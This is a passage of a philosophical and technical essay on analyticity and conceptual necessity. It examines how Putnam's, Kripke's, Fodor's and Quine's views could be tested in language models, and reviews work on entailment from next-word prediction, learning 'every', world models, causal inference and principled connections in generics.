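Grice and Strawson's best example compares two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says the child understands Russell's Theory of Types, a difficult piece of logic, the listener doesn't believe it, but has to concede if the child then explains the theory and answers questions about it. If someone says the child is an adult, the listener first looks for another reading, perhaps that the child is very sensible or has stopped growing. When the speaker rejects these readings, the listener concludes that the claim is one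 he doesn't understand. The speaker couldn't produce any child who would make it literally true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* connects the example to the distinction between revising a belief after recognising that it was false and revising a concept, which also changes the meaning of a word.

A researcher could run both conversations with a model and add evidence at each turn. A model that encodes the distinction should eventually accept the claim about the prodigy, but should keep asking what the speaker means by "adult". A follower of Quine might answer that people react with incomprehension whenever someone denies a deeply entrenched belief. The black dogs example is evidence against this. Most people would react strongly to "There have never been any black dogs", but they would think the speaker was wrong or mad, and wouldn't ask what he meant by "dog".

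### Whether understanding is enough

Boghossian (1996), in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, agreed with Quine that no sentence is true because of its meaning alone. "Either snow is white or it isn't", for example, expresses something that was already so before anyone had words for snow. But he defended the part of the traditional idea that concerns justification. As he later put it, a sentence is epistemically analytic if a person can be justified in believing it merely by understanding it.

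The bachelor sentence shows how this might work. Someone who understands "bachelor" can replace it with "unmarried man", which turns the sentence into a truth of logic, and so is justified in believing it without studying any bachelors. Boghossian acknowledges that this assumes people can know without investigation which words are synonyms and which sentences are truths of logic. The account also leaves out sentences like "Whatever is red all over is not blue", which no substitution of synonyms seems to turn into a truth of logic. His main argument against Quine is that rejecting epistemic analyticity requires holding that there are no definite facts about what words mean, a view most philosophers don't accept. In *A note in defence of Boghossian's epistemic analyticity*, Smit (2023) defends this argument against two published attacks that he thinks misconstrue it.

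Timothy Williamson replies that someone can understand a supposed conceptual truth without believing it. He imagines two fluent English speakers who reject "every vixen is a female fox". Peter thinks that "every vixen" implies that there is at least one vixen, and a conspiracy theory has persuaded him that there are no foxes. Stephen thinks that sentences applying a vague word to borderline cases are neither true nor false. Because he counts some ancestors of modern foxes as borderline cases, he concludes that the generalisation is not true either. Both men are wrong, but they know what "vixen" means. They use the word as other people do, and their friends can argue with them about logic and foxes without teaching them any English.

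Boghossian's definition still holds in a narrow sense, because it concerns what a person is justified in believing, and people can fail to believe what they are justified in believing. But Williamson's case seriously weakens the idea that having a concept requires agreeing with a particular sentence. A model that rejects the vixen sentence may have the concept of a vixen and a strange view about "every". A researcher would have to test it on other sentences, such as "Vicky is a vixen, so Vicky is female", before concluding that anything was wrong with its concept of a vixen.

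Williamson's disagreement with Boghossian goes further. *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023) explains that he also sees no interesting difference between how people justify some standard examples of a priori knowledge and how they can justify other beliefs. One of his examples compares "All crimson things are red" with "All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red". A person might settle either by imagining the thing and judging its colour, using a skill sharpened by experience. If Williamson is right, a network could reach a conceptual truth and an ordinary fact by such similar computations that we could not use them to tell the two apart.

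### Robot cats

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam questioned whether "cats are animals" is true by definition, as "bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. He imagined people discovering that the things they call cats are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars. He thought they would say that cats had turned out to be robots. If so, the meaning of "cat" doesn't guarantee that cats are animals.

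The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz objected that if the things we call cats turned out to be robots, we should conclude that there are no cats. Putnam replied in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that this gets English wrong. "There are no cats in the world" would make sense if we discovered that everyone had been hallucinating, but it would be a very odd thing to say about robots that people had been feeding for years. He thought people use "cat" for whatever shares the hidden structure of the local cats, even if they don't know what that structure is. He extended the point to artifacts with an example from Rogers Albritton. Suppose people look at pencils under a microscope and find nerves, then watch them spawn and see the young grow into full-sized pencils. Because this is conceivable, "pencils are artifacts" isn't analytic either.

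In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) held that most general names have no explicit definition, but he made an exception for "bachelor", which he defined as "man who has never been married". He called such terms one-criterion words because he thought there was only one way to tell whether they apply. Jerry Fodor objected that there are plenty of ways to spot a bachelor, such as asking his friends or seeing whether he goes to singles bars. Fodor suggested that these other ways depend on the man's marital status, which doesn't depend on them, and that this makes the definition look analytic when it isn't.

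The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses polio to show that the only way to recognise something need not be part of its definition. Doctors could once recognise polio only by symptoms such as paralysis, or by methods that depended on those symptoms, but "All polio cases exhibit paralysis" still wasn't true by definition. The entry offers a better criterion, which is whether people would think a word had changed its meaning if it were applied differently. Nobody would think "polio" had changed its meaning if a doctor revised the test for it, but everybody would think "bachelor" had if somebody proposed using it for women too.

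By 1975 Putnam had doubts about most one-criterion words. He thought pediatricians might turn out to be Martian spies rather than doctors, which would mean that "pediatrician" and "doctor specializing in the care of children" are not synonyms. He was more confident about words like "hunter", whose meaning comes from "one who hunts".

A set of test sentences for conceptual necessities would probably include "cats are animals" and "pencils are artifacts", and a model that rejected either one when given Putnam's stories would be marked wrong for an answer that he considered correct. The wording of the question matters too. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, asks how cats "might" be robots when everyone knows that they aren't. A model asked whether cats might be robots could reasonably say no. It is better to tell the model that the discovery has been made and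 then ask whether there are any cats.

### Two ways of supposing

Kripke argued that some necessary truths, such as that gold has atomic number 79, can't be known from concepts alone. On his view water is necessarily H2O, but a farmer in 1700 had the concept of water and knew nothing about hydrogen. A test of only the relations between concepts would therefore miss this necessity.

Putnam imagines a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Visitors from Earth who analysed it would say that it wasn't water. All water could have been vapour, but it could not have been XYZ. Suppose that writers on both planets produced exactly the same books before anyone knew any chemistry. Two networks trained in the same way on those books would have the same weights, so inspecting the networks could not reveal that "water" stood for different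 substances on the two planets, with different necessary properties.

Not every substance word involves a necessity of this kind. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but have quite different chemistry. People can learn of the chemical difference only by examining the stones.

Two-dimensional semantics, an approach associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, explains how "water is H2O" can be both necessary and a discovery. It separates two roles that a possible world can play. Speakers may suppose that a world is actual, in which case it settles what their words refer to. Or they may keep their words as they are and describe the world as a way things might have been. For "water is H2O", the results are:

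| | Describing a world with H2O in the lakes | Describing a world with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppose the actual lakes hold H2O** | True | True |
| **Suppose the actual lakes hold XYZ** | False | False |

If the actual lakes hold H2O, "water" refers to H2O, and it still does when people talk about lakes full of XYZ. That gives "true" all along the top row. If the actual lakes turn out to hold XYZ, "water" has referred to XYZ all along, and the sentence is false in both columns. Write V(w, v) for the truth value of a sentence when w is the actual world and v is the world it describes, and @ for the world that really is actual. Then

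$$\text{metaphysically necessary} \iff V(@, v) = \text{true for every } v$$

$$\text{cannot turn out false} \iff V(w, w) = \text{true for every } w$$

On this approach, the second condition captures conceptual necessity. "Bachelors are unmarried" meets both conditions, and "water is H2O" meets only the first. Kripke also gave an example that meets only the second. While a stick in Paris served as the standard for the metre, it could not have turned out to be any length other than one metre, but it would have been shorter if somebody had broken a piece off.

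A researcher can put the two kinds of supposition to a model as separate questions:

1. Suppose chemists find that they were wrong, and that the liquid in lakes and taps has always been XYZ. Is water H2O?
2. The liquid in lakes and taps is H2O. Suppose it had been XYZ instead. Would that liquid have been water?

The answer to both should be no, but for different reasons. In the first case, water has turned out to be XYZ, while in the second, the lakes would have held something other than water. The difference is clearer with Putnam's cats. If cats turn out to be robots, then cats are robots, but if Martians had filled the world with robots instead of cats, those robots would not have been cats. The distinction makes no difference for bachelors. If the town's supposed bachelors all turn out to have married in secret, they are not bachelors, and if they had all married in secret, they would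 not have been bachelors. A model that encodes this relation as a conceptual necessity should therefore deny, on either supposition, that there are married bachelors. Since philosophers have written a great deal about Twin Earth, the researcher should use invented substances and animals, and give the model the facts about them.

Quine's objection still partly applies to these questions. Chalmers proposes to find out what someone means by a word by asking whether it applies in many possible cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the person has to know which cases count as possible. The rules of logic alone don't exclude a married bachelor. Counting only the cases a person can imagine excludes too much, since many people can't imagine curved space-time. Excluding exactly the right cases seems to require defining "possible" as "possible, given what the words mean", which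 belongs to Quine's circle. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by describing a case in plain terms and asking the model whether the word applies. The model then doesn't have to judge what is possible, although the researcher still does.

### Fodor's atomism

Fodor held that no particular inference is part of having a concept. On his theory, simplified a little, a symbol in the mind means *horse* if two conditions hold:

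- Under some conditions, perhaps good light and a clear view, it is a law that the symbol occurs if and only if there is a horse.
- Its other occurrences, for example when someone mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark, depend on that law, and the law doesn't depend on them.

Neither condition requires the person to draw any particular inference, so somebody could have the concept of a bachelor and fail to conclude that bachelors are unmarried. It might still be necessary that bachelors are unmarried, but that would be a fact about bachelors that he had missed, much as the farmer had missed the fact about water.

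People who study networks often take an approach similar to Fodor's without meaning to. They label a sparse autoencoder feature "bachelor" without checking whether it leads the network to infer "unmarried". Fodor would see no reason to remove the label if it didn't, but he might object that the feature responds to writing about bachelors. It is a difficult question for his theory whether a text-only network has the right sort of connection to bachelors themselves through the people who wrote about them.

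Fodor's theory has particular trouble with things that don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions perfectly flat surfaces, immortal souls and Euclidean figures. If the symbols for these things have nothing to respond to, the theory seems to give them all the same meaning. This problem affects a standard example of a conceptual necessity, "squares have four sides", because a perfect square is a Euclidean figure. It is hard to see how a thought about squares differs from a thought about triangles if the number of sides plays no role.

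The philosopher Paul Horwich proposes that a word's meaning comes from the use that explains its other uses, which would let some inferences count as part of meaning again. People call roses and stop signs "red" because they use the word for a certain apparent colour in good light, and not the other way round. Researchers could look for the same asymmetry in a network. If the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is basic, removing it should also disturb the links to "has no wife" and "could get married tomorrow", while removing either of those should leave the link to "unmarried" in place.

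The polio example shows that such an asymmetry can also come from the state of medical knowledge. Scientific terms like "space" or "species" may have no basic use, only a cluster of claims that people revise together. Another drawback of Horwich's proposal for philosophers is that people can't discover by reflection which of their uses are basic. That matters less with a network, since a researcher can change its hidden states and see what happens.

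### What each position predicts

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred relations and measures how hard it is to change a model's answers about each one, for instance by adding contrary evidence to a prompt or by training the model on false facts. If conceptual necessity is a yes-or-no property that the model has learned, "bachelors are unmarried" should behave differently from "there have been black dogs", even if both are equally hard to change. With enough contrary evidence, the model's answers should concede that the photographs of black dogs were fakes, but for bachelors they should challenge the evidence or the use of the word. Putnam would expect the second response for far fewer words than the researcher first listed, and not for "cat" or "pencil".

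Quine would expect relations to fall on a single continuous scale of how strongly the model resists revising them. The relation between "black dog" and "dog" would be near the top, and the one between "fortnight" and "fourteen days" perhaps some way below. Researchers should then report each relation's position on the scale without asking whether it is "really" conceptual. This ranking would still help an engineer see which conclusions the model would keep when given unexpected evidence. But it would not show whether those conclusions are true, since a model can strongly resist revising a false one.

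If Fodor is right, the measurements describe the model's beliefs about bachelors but don't show whether it has the concept. To find that out, a researcher would have to check whether the feature labeled "bachelor" responds to bachelors, including those who live with a partner and have never gone to a singles bar.

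## Mathematical results on what data can determine

A language model can learn the difference between necessary and merely regular relations from its data only if the data contain some trace of it. The town's records contain none, since the unmarried and phone columns are identical for all 300 bachelors. Ordinary text is more useful here because writers rarely add that a bachelor is unmarried, whereas a clerk fills in every column.

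### Entailment from what writers leave out

A theorem from 2022 uses writers' habit of avoiding redundancy to test for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the theorem and tests it on real language models. In its example, someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which would contradict the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which would add nothing to it. "One is orange" would be fine.

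The theorem assumes that all the text comes from Gricean speakers, named after the same Paul Grice who defended analyticity against Quine. He held that people in conversation try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. A Gricean speaker who believes that the world is in state *w*, and has already said *x*, says *y* next with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(i_\ell(y \mid x, w) - c(y)\big)$$

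where i is the information that *y* would give a listener who has taken in *x*, and c(y) is the cost of saying it, which is higher for long sentences. A sentence that only repeats what the listener knows has i = 0, and a false one has a negative value. The speaker can also stop, which the theorem treats as saying a special sentence, $, that conveys nothing. The corpus mixes texts by many such speakers with different beliefs. The language model must also be ideal, meaning that its probabilities exactly match how often these speakers would produce each text.

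Under these assumptions, and with one exception, *x* entails *y* if and only if this score is zero:

$$\hat{E}_p(x,y) = \log r(x,y) - \log r(y,y), \qquad \text{where } r(x,y) = \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}$$

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and p(x$) is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. So r(x,y) compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping at *x*. The term r(y,y) uses p(yy) and p(y$) to make the same comparison for repeating *y*, which would be completely redundant. A score of zero therefore means that *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself.

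Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 texts begin "Tom is a bachelor". Of these, 600 stop there, 60 continue with "Tom is unmarried" and 300 continue with "Tom owns a phone". Suppose also that writers who begin with "Tom is unmarried" or "Tom owns a phone" repeat the sentence once for every ten times they stop. The scores are

$$\text{unmarried: } \log\frac{60}{600} - \log\frac{1}{10} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{phone: } \log\frac{300}{600} - \log\frac{1}{10} = \log 5 \approx 1.61$$

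The test counts "Tom is unmarried" as entailed and "Tom owns a phone" as news.

The proof considers one state of the world at a time. In any state where Tom is a bachelor, "Tom is unmarried" gives the listener no new information, so the speaker's preference between saying it and stopping depends only on the costs. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(c($) − c(y)), which is 0.1 in the example. This ratio is the same in every such state, so averaging over speakers doesn't change it. Repeating "Tom is unmarried" also adds no information and so has the same ratio. Subtracting the logarithm of one ratio from that of the other therefore removes the costs, which nobody can observe directly. For "Tom owns a phone", the ratio varies between states. Speakers often say it where it is true, because it is informative, and avoid it where it is false, so the average will usually not be 0.1.

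The test can fail when these two effects cancel. If very few bachelors owned phones, writers could seldom say truthfully that Tom had one, and the ratio could fall from 0.5 to exactly 0.1. The test would then wrongly count being a bachelor as entailing owning a phone, when being a bachelor almost rules that out. This problem affects rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other, and Merrill and colleagues mention an erratum to the original theorem that covers it.

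The theorem's score measures entailment, not simply how often bachelors are unmarried, which supports the hope of finding more than correlations in text. But it measures entailment only across the states of the world that some writer takes seriously. If everyone knows that the council gives all bachelors phones, "Tom owns a phone" is as redundant as "Tom is unmarried", and both score zero. Old European books would presumably give the same result for swans and whiteness. In Carnap's terms, the test can't distinguish a state description with a weight of zero from one that a meaning postulate has removed. Fiction, jokes and hypothetical questions help, because they can include a bachelor without a phone even if the town has none. It is an empirical question whether people write about enough strange cases that only conceptual necessities score zero.

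A more general version of the theorem doesn't require Gricean speakers. If any two different accounts of which sentences entail which would give some text different probabilities, then an ideal model's probabilities determine which sentences entail which. The proof doesn't supply a method for extracting the entailments from the probabilities, and there may be none that a computer could carry out. The condition fails for Earth and Twin Earth, whose writers produced exactly the same books.

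### The test on real models

Applying the test by counting sentences in a corpus is impractical. Under rough assumptions, reliable scores for four-word sentences would require about ten billion sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, and each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times GPT-3's training text. A language model can do better because it estimates probabilities for sentences it has never encountered. But people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so a model incurs almost no penalty in training for getting p(yy) wrong.

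In the first trials, researchers therefore used simulated Gricean speakers instead of real language. The simulation had seven possible utterances and three possible states of the world, and generated up to ten million texts. Even a trigram model, which predicts each item from the two before it, gave scores much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for other pairs.

Merrill and colleagues then turned to English. They used the smallest and largest versions of six families of model, among them GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. These ranged from 117 million to 70 billion weights, and all of them are at least three years old. The sentence pairs came from four large collections in which crowd workers had helped to write the pairs and judge whether one sentence entailed the other, and from five smaller sets that the researchers generated from templates:

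| Source of pairs | Example of an entailed pair | Number of pairs | Entailed pairs tended to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general collections | Varied | About 600,000 | Higher |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed → Some of the crops failed | 780 | Higher |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia → Mia was seen | 2,160 | Higher |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake → Liam baked a cake | 720 | Higher |
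| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed → At least one of the crops failed | 260 | Mostly lower |
| Connectives | I saw James → I saw James or Olivia | 1,800 | Lower |

Merrill and colleagues measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random entailed pair above a random non-entailed pair, so guessing gets 50%. On the general collections, the score did well above chance, though not perfectly, and it beat a baseline that used only sentence length. However, the theorem implies that entailed pairs should score near zero and other pairs higher, whereas in these models the entailed pairs scored higher. The researchers had to reverse the sign of every term to get a working test. When they let a simple regression choose the weights, it generally chose the reversed signs too.

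The reversed test worked better in models that predicted text better. In one model with 12 billion weights, the test's accuracy on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training. This suggests that learning to predict text gives the models whatever the test detects.

Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. They searched books, news, Wikipedia and online reviews for sentences that followed entirely from the five sentences before them. They estimated that a Gricean speaker would write at most one such sentence in about 22,000. The lowest rate they found was about one in 400, in Wikipedia, and the rate in one collection of news articles was about one in 50. About 44% of these sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained that his beer contained a lemon and then added that it was not an orange. Another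 36% were summaries or conclusions.

The reversal doesn't seem to be explained by writers repeating themselves for inattentive readers. Merrill and colleagues allowed for this by putting the first sentence into the test five times, so that a reader could hardly miss it, but the test still worked better with its signs reversed. The repetition did improve the test's accuracy, but adding blank spaces produced much of the same improvement, so the models had probably just benefited from more computation.

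Conclusions are a more promising explanation. A writer who has set out the reasons for *y* has made *y* easier to take in, which lowers its cost. If Δ(x,y) is the reduction in cost, the score becomes

$$\hat{E}_p(x,y) = E(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y)$$

where E is the score for an ordinary Gricean speaker. When the reduction is large, entailed pairs can score higher than others, because a sentence that entails *y* often helps to explain it. This might also account for the connectives. "I saw James" does nothing to prepare a reader for "I saw James or Olivia", which brings in somebody new. Merrill and colleagues call the account preliminary, and they acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal instead.

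Writers who aimed only to be truthful would also produce the reversed direction. Suppose they picked their next sentence at random from all the true ones. After "Tom is a bachelor", they could add "Tom is unmarried" whenever they could stop, so that sentence would score zero. They could add "Tom owns a phone" only some of the time, so its score would be negative. The direction of the test therefore depends on whether writers' wish to say something new outweighs the risk that a new sentence is false.

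The reversal makes the result much less useful as evidence about necessity. The original test would have detected entailment from the *absence* of a sentence that might otherwise be expected, which an association between topics would not produce. The reversed test detects that *y* is unusually likely after *x*, which can happen for many reasons besides entailment. For example, "Tom owns a phone" might score highly after "Tom runs a taxi firm". Merrill and colleagues got similar results when they left out contradictory pairs, but they didn't separately test pairs in which the second sentence is almost certain without being entailed. They also use "entailment" more broadly than a philosopher interested in conceptual necessity would. In one of their examples, "Olivia lives in Paris" entails "Olivia lives in France", an inference that depends on where the border is.

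Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit that sounds as if it should rule out tests of this kind altogether. But their subject is what a particular speaker intends, not what follows from a sentence. They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and divide the uncertainty that the words leave into two parts:

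$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only context can remove. If someone says "He's here" and could equally well mean any of four friends, the bound implies that no system can identify the right friend from those words alone more than a quarter of the time, however much text it has learned from.

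The bound doesn't prevent a model from learning that bachelors are unmarried, because that holds whichever friend the speaker means. But it is relevant to the choice of test sentences. "Bachelor" can also mean someone with a first degree, and many of those people are married, so a researcher has to supply enough context to make the sense clear. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, and a language model usually has that.

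### Learning "every" from finite lists

Conceptual necessity concerns every conceivable case. In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argue that language models can't learn the meaning of "every". If so, the models can't learn semantic consequence either, because one sentence follows from another when it is true in every possible situation where the other is true. Asher and colleagues think the same problem affects "always", "possibly" and "necessarily".

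They imagine an infinite series of objects and a string that records whether each one is blue: "a₁ is blue, a₂ is not blue", and so on. Each infinite string describes one possible situation, and a sentence about the objects corresponds to the set of strings that make it true. The Borel hierarchy classifies such sets by how complicated they are to build from simple ones. At the bottom of the hierarchy, this comes down to how much of a string someone has to read to find out whether it belongs to the set:

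- **Δ⁰₁**, such as "the first three objects are blue". Some finite beginning of the string always settles the question.
- **Σ⁰₁**, such as "something is not blue". A finite beginning can confirm this but never refute it.
- **Π⁰₁**, such as "everything is blue". A finite beginning can refute this but never confirm it, because the next object might be red.

Every Δ⁰₁ set also counts as Σ⁰₁ and as Π⁰₁, but "everything is blue" is not Δ⁰₁. If Bᵢ is the set of strings in which object *i* is blue, the set for "everything is blue" is what infinitely many of these sets have in common:

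$$h_\forall = \bigcap_{i=1}^{\infty} B_i$$

According to the paper's main theorem, a language model trained on strings up to some length can learn Δ⁰₁ sets for which membership can be decided from a short initial segment, but it can't learn the universal claim "everything is blue" or anything higher in the hierarchy.

This depends heavily on what counts as learning. On their definition, a model has learned a hypothesis *h* if, after a finite amount of training, there is a fixed threshold α such that

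$$\mu(s \mid h) > \alpha \iff s \in h$$

where μ(s | h) is the probability that the model gives to the string *s* if *h* is true. They also require α to be higher than the string's probability before training. A model calculates the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so the result shrinks as the string gets longer. Suppose that, given "everything is blue", a model gives each new object a 99% chance of being blue. A list of *n* blue objects then has a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% at the 459th object. A lower threshold only postpones the problem, so no single threshold works for lists of every length.

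But someone can give a long string a low probability without being ignorant. Anyone who knows that a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of less than one in a million. Asher and colleagues treat the probability of a list given the concept as if it were the probability that the list falls under the concept. A simple program can read a list item by item and answer "no" if any item isn't blue and "yes" otherwise. It will be right about finite lists of any length without assigning a probability to any of them. When a user asks a language model whether everything on a list is blue, the relevant probabilities are those of "yes" and "no", which Asher and colleagues' definition doesn't cover.

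The proof also seems to have a gap. Asher and colleagues note that a string's probability keeps falling as the string gets longer, and conclude that it must eventually fall by any given amount. But a falling quantity can level off. If the probability that the next object is blue rose from 3/4 to 8/9 to 15/16 and so on, the probability of the whole list would never drop below one half. Real networks probably can't produce probabilities that keep approaching 1 in this way, because the scores they compute are bounded, but the conclusion needs that extra premise.

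The theorem also depends on infinite domains. If there are only ten objects, "everything is blue" amounts to ten claims joined by "and", which is Δ⁰₁. Asher and colleagues reply that this isn't what "every" means, since the ten claims could all be true while an eleventh object was red. They also claim that each model has some maximum length beyond which it can't learn the concept even for finite lists. They argue that a model that could learn it at every finite length would have learned it for infinite lists too. This doesn't follow from their definition, because the threshold may be different for each length. In the 99% example, a threshold just below 0.99ⁿ works for all lists of length *n*, but no single threshold works for every *n*.

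They also tested some models on short lists. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, judged whether two objects were both a certain colour. It was right in all five cases where they were and wrong in all five where they weren't. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, had to spot that one object on a list was the wrong colour. It succeeded in 4 of 53 cases, none of them with five or more objects. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better but were erratic, and often said everything was blue when the list left out the colour of one object. A limit on infinite sets can't explain mistakes about two objects. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

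Another version of the argument doesn't rely on shrinking probabilities. After *n* blue objects, "everything is blue" fits the data, but so does every other pattern for the objects still to come, including one where none of them are blue. There are 2ᵐ patterns for the next *m* objects alone. If a model starts out treating all of these hypotheses as equally likely, the data never give it a reason to prefer "everything is blue". This is correct, and it resembles Hume's point about experience, though Asher and colleagues say their limit on finite lists goes further. But a learner without initial preferences could never learn to expect anything. Children also hear "every" only a finite number of times, so they must have some preference for general rules, and the argument doesn't show whether neural networks have one too.

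### A preference for simple solutions

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that a network will recover the hidden variables that produced its data if it learns several tasks that all depend on those variables and favours solutions of low degree. The tasks can be complicated, non-linear functions of the variables. The proof also requires further assumptions, which they describe as mild.

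Their analysis uses Boolean variables, which have only two values, such as +1 and −1. Any function of such variables equals a sum of products, called its Fourier–Walsh expansion. The function's degree is the largest number of different variables in any one product. For example, u₁ + u₂ has degree 1 and u₁u₂ has degree 2.

An invented example shows why it matters that there are several tasks. Two hidden switches, u₁ and u₂, are each up (+1) or down (−1). A network receives readings from two sensors. One sensor shows only whether the switches match, and the other shows the position of the second switch:

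$$x_1 = u_1 u_2, \qquad x_2 = u_2$$

The network has to predict two bells, one of which rings when u₁ is up and the other when u₂ is up. Since u₁ = x₁x₂, the bell for u₁ has degree 2 in the sensor readings, while the bell for u₂ has degree 1. Both have degree 1 in the switches. A network that favours low-degree functions from its internal variables to its predictions will therefore do better if those variables represent the switches, even though the switches never appear in its data. If it only had to predict the bell for u₂, the second sensor would be enough, and computing u₁ would not help.

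Zhang and colleagues warn that recovery is sensitive to the network's architecture. This makes sense because the preference for low degree is a property of the network, not the data, and different designs may make different functions easy to learn. One network may therefore fail to recover the variables even if another recovered them from the same data. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular language model has the required preference. A network can predict planetary orbits accurately without recovering the law of gravity.

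A preference for simplicity answers the argument from equally likely hypotheses, since "everything is blue" is simpler than "the first hundred objects are blue and the rest are not". But the same preference would lead a network trained on old European books to infer "all swans are white", and one trained on the town's records to infer "all bachelors own phones". Both rules are simple and have no exceptions in the data. A network can therefore generalise beyond its data, and usually be right, without encoding which of its rules could have been false.

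### Same observations, different mechanisms

A network that has recovered the right variables may still lack the information to predict what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Suppose that two buildings each have a red lamp and a green lamp. In building A, a timer switches the red lamp on, and the red lamp's circuit switches on the green one. In building B, the timer switches on each lamp separately. Both timers come on every other evening, at random:

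| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps are on | 50% of evenings | 50% of evenings |
| Both lamps are off | 50% of evenings | 50% of evenings |
| Green is on when someone has switched red on by hand | 100% of evenings | 50% of evenings |

If nobody touches the lamps, the records from the two buildings will look the same however long they continue. In the usual notation, where "do" marks an intervention,

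$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{red}) = 1 \text{ in both buildings}, \qquad P(\text{green} \mid do(\text{red})) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in A} \\ 1/2 & \text{in B} \end{cases}$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about causal systems in three levels: what to expect after observing something, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, answers at a lower level almost never determine all answers at a higher one. "Almost never" means that if someone picked a causal system at random from all possible ones, the probability would be zero that complete knowledge of its observations settled every question about interventions. The probability would also be zero that complete knowledge of the effects of interventions settled every question about particular cases.

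A drug trial can show how an intervention affects a group without showing how it affects each patient. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial has the same result either way. But a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug in the first case and not in the second. Goodman's test for counterfactual support relies on questions of this kind, which even perfect experimental data may not settle.

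The theorem restricts language models less than it might appear to, because people write about experiments. Ordinary training text can describe an intervention, such as someone switching on the red lamp by hand and the green one staying off. It can also include explanations of how timers and circuits work. Even the records of the lamps would determine what happens when somebody flips the switch, given a suitable assumption, such as that nothing but the red lamp affects the green one.

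Conceptual necessity seems at first to raise the same problem. The town's records fit both the hypothesis that bachelors must own phones and the hypothesis that they just happen to, as the lamp records fit both kinds of wiring. In each case, the hypotheses differ only about what the records don't cover.

An experimenter can test the wiring by switching on the red lamp, but no similar test is possible for Tom. Nobody can make him a married man while keeping him a bachelor, because marrying him off changes both things at once. There is no mechanism between them to interrupt. For this reason, people who build causal models usually avoid including two variables when one is defined in terms of the other. But the impossibility of an experiment doesn't by itself show that a relation is conceptual, because physics also rules out some experiments, such as making a spaceship travel faster than light.

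A closer analogy to the two buildings is two towns that use the same word differently. In one town, "bachelor" means an unmarried man. In the other, it means a man on the council's list for free phones, which so far has always consisted of exactly the unmarried men, so the two towns have the same records. A visitor could find out which town she is in by describing a man who got married yesterday and is still on the list, and asking people whether he is a bachelor. The man can be imaginary, because her question is about how people use the word. Imagining a hand on the switch of the red lamp, by contrast, wouldn't help her find out how a building was wired. In this respect, text is better evidence about conceptual relations than about causal ones, as long as people have written about enough odd cases.

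## Experiments on principled and merely statistical properties

People often write sentences such as "dogs bark" and "dogs wear collars", which linguists call generics. A generic makes a claim about a kind of thing without a word like "all" or "most", and it can be true despite exceptions. Some dogs never bark, and many have no collar. But barking seems to be part of being a dog in a way that wearing a collar isn't. Psychologists have measured how people draw this distinction, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

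### The distinction in people

Prasada and Dillingham (2006), in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, reported six experiments on the links people see between a kind and its properties. They called some of these links principled connections, which people explain by the kind itself. For example, people readily say that something tells the time because it is a watch. The link between barns and redness is merely statistical. Most barns are red, but people find it much less natural to say that something is red because it is a barn.

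People also think there is something wrong with a watch that doesn't tell the time, but not with a barn that isn't red. *Representation of Principled Connections* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2009) found this difference even between properties that were equally common in their kinds. *The development of principled connections and kind representations* (Haward, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) put similar questions to 43 children aged four or five, 33 aged six or seven, and 36 adults. All the groups made the distinction, and age had no effect on how sharply they made it.

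Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, repeated the test on 84 American adults before they turned to models. They used 208 generics and four questions, here with wings as the example:

- How true is it that airplanes have wings?
- How true is it that, because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings?
- How likely are airplanes to have wings? (This measures prevalence.)
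- If an unknown thing has wings, how likely is it to be an airplane? (This measures cue validity.)

On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated "airplanes have wings" 2.9 on average, and adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the rating only to 2.6. The same addition lowered "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. The general pattern remained after Hu and colleagues controlled for prevalence and cue validity. These controls matter because wings are more common on airplanes than passengers are, which could otherwise explain the difference.

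### Whether association could produce it

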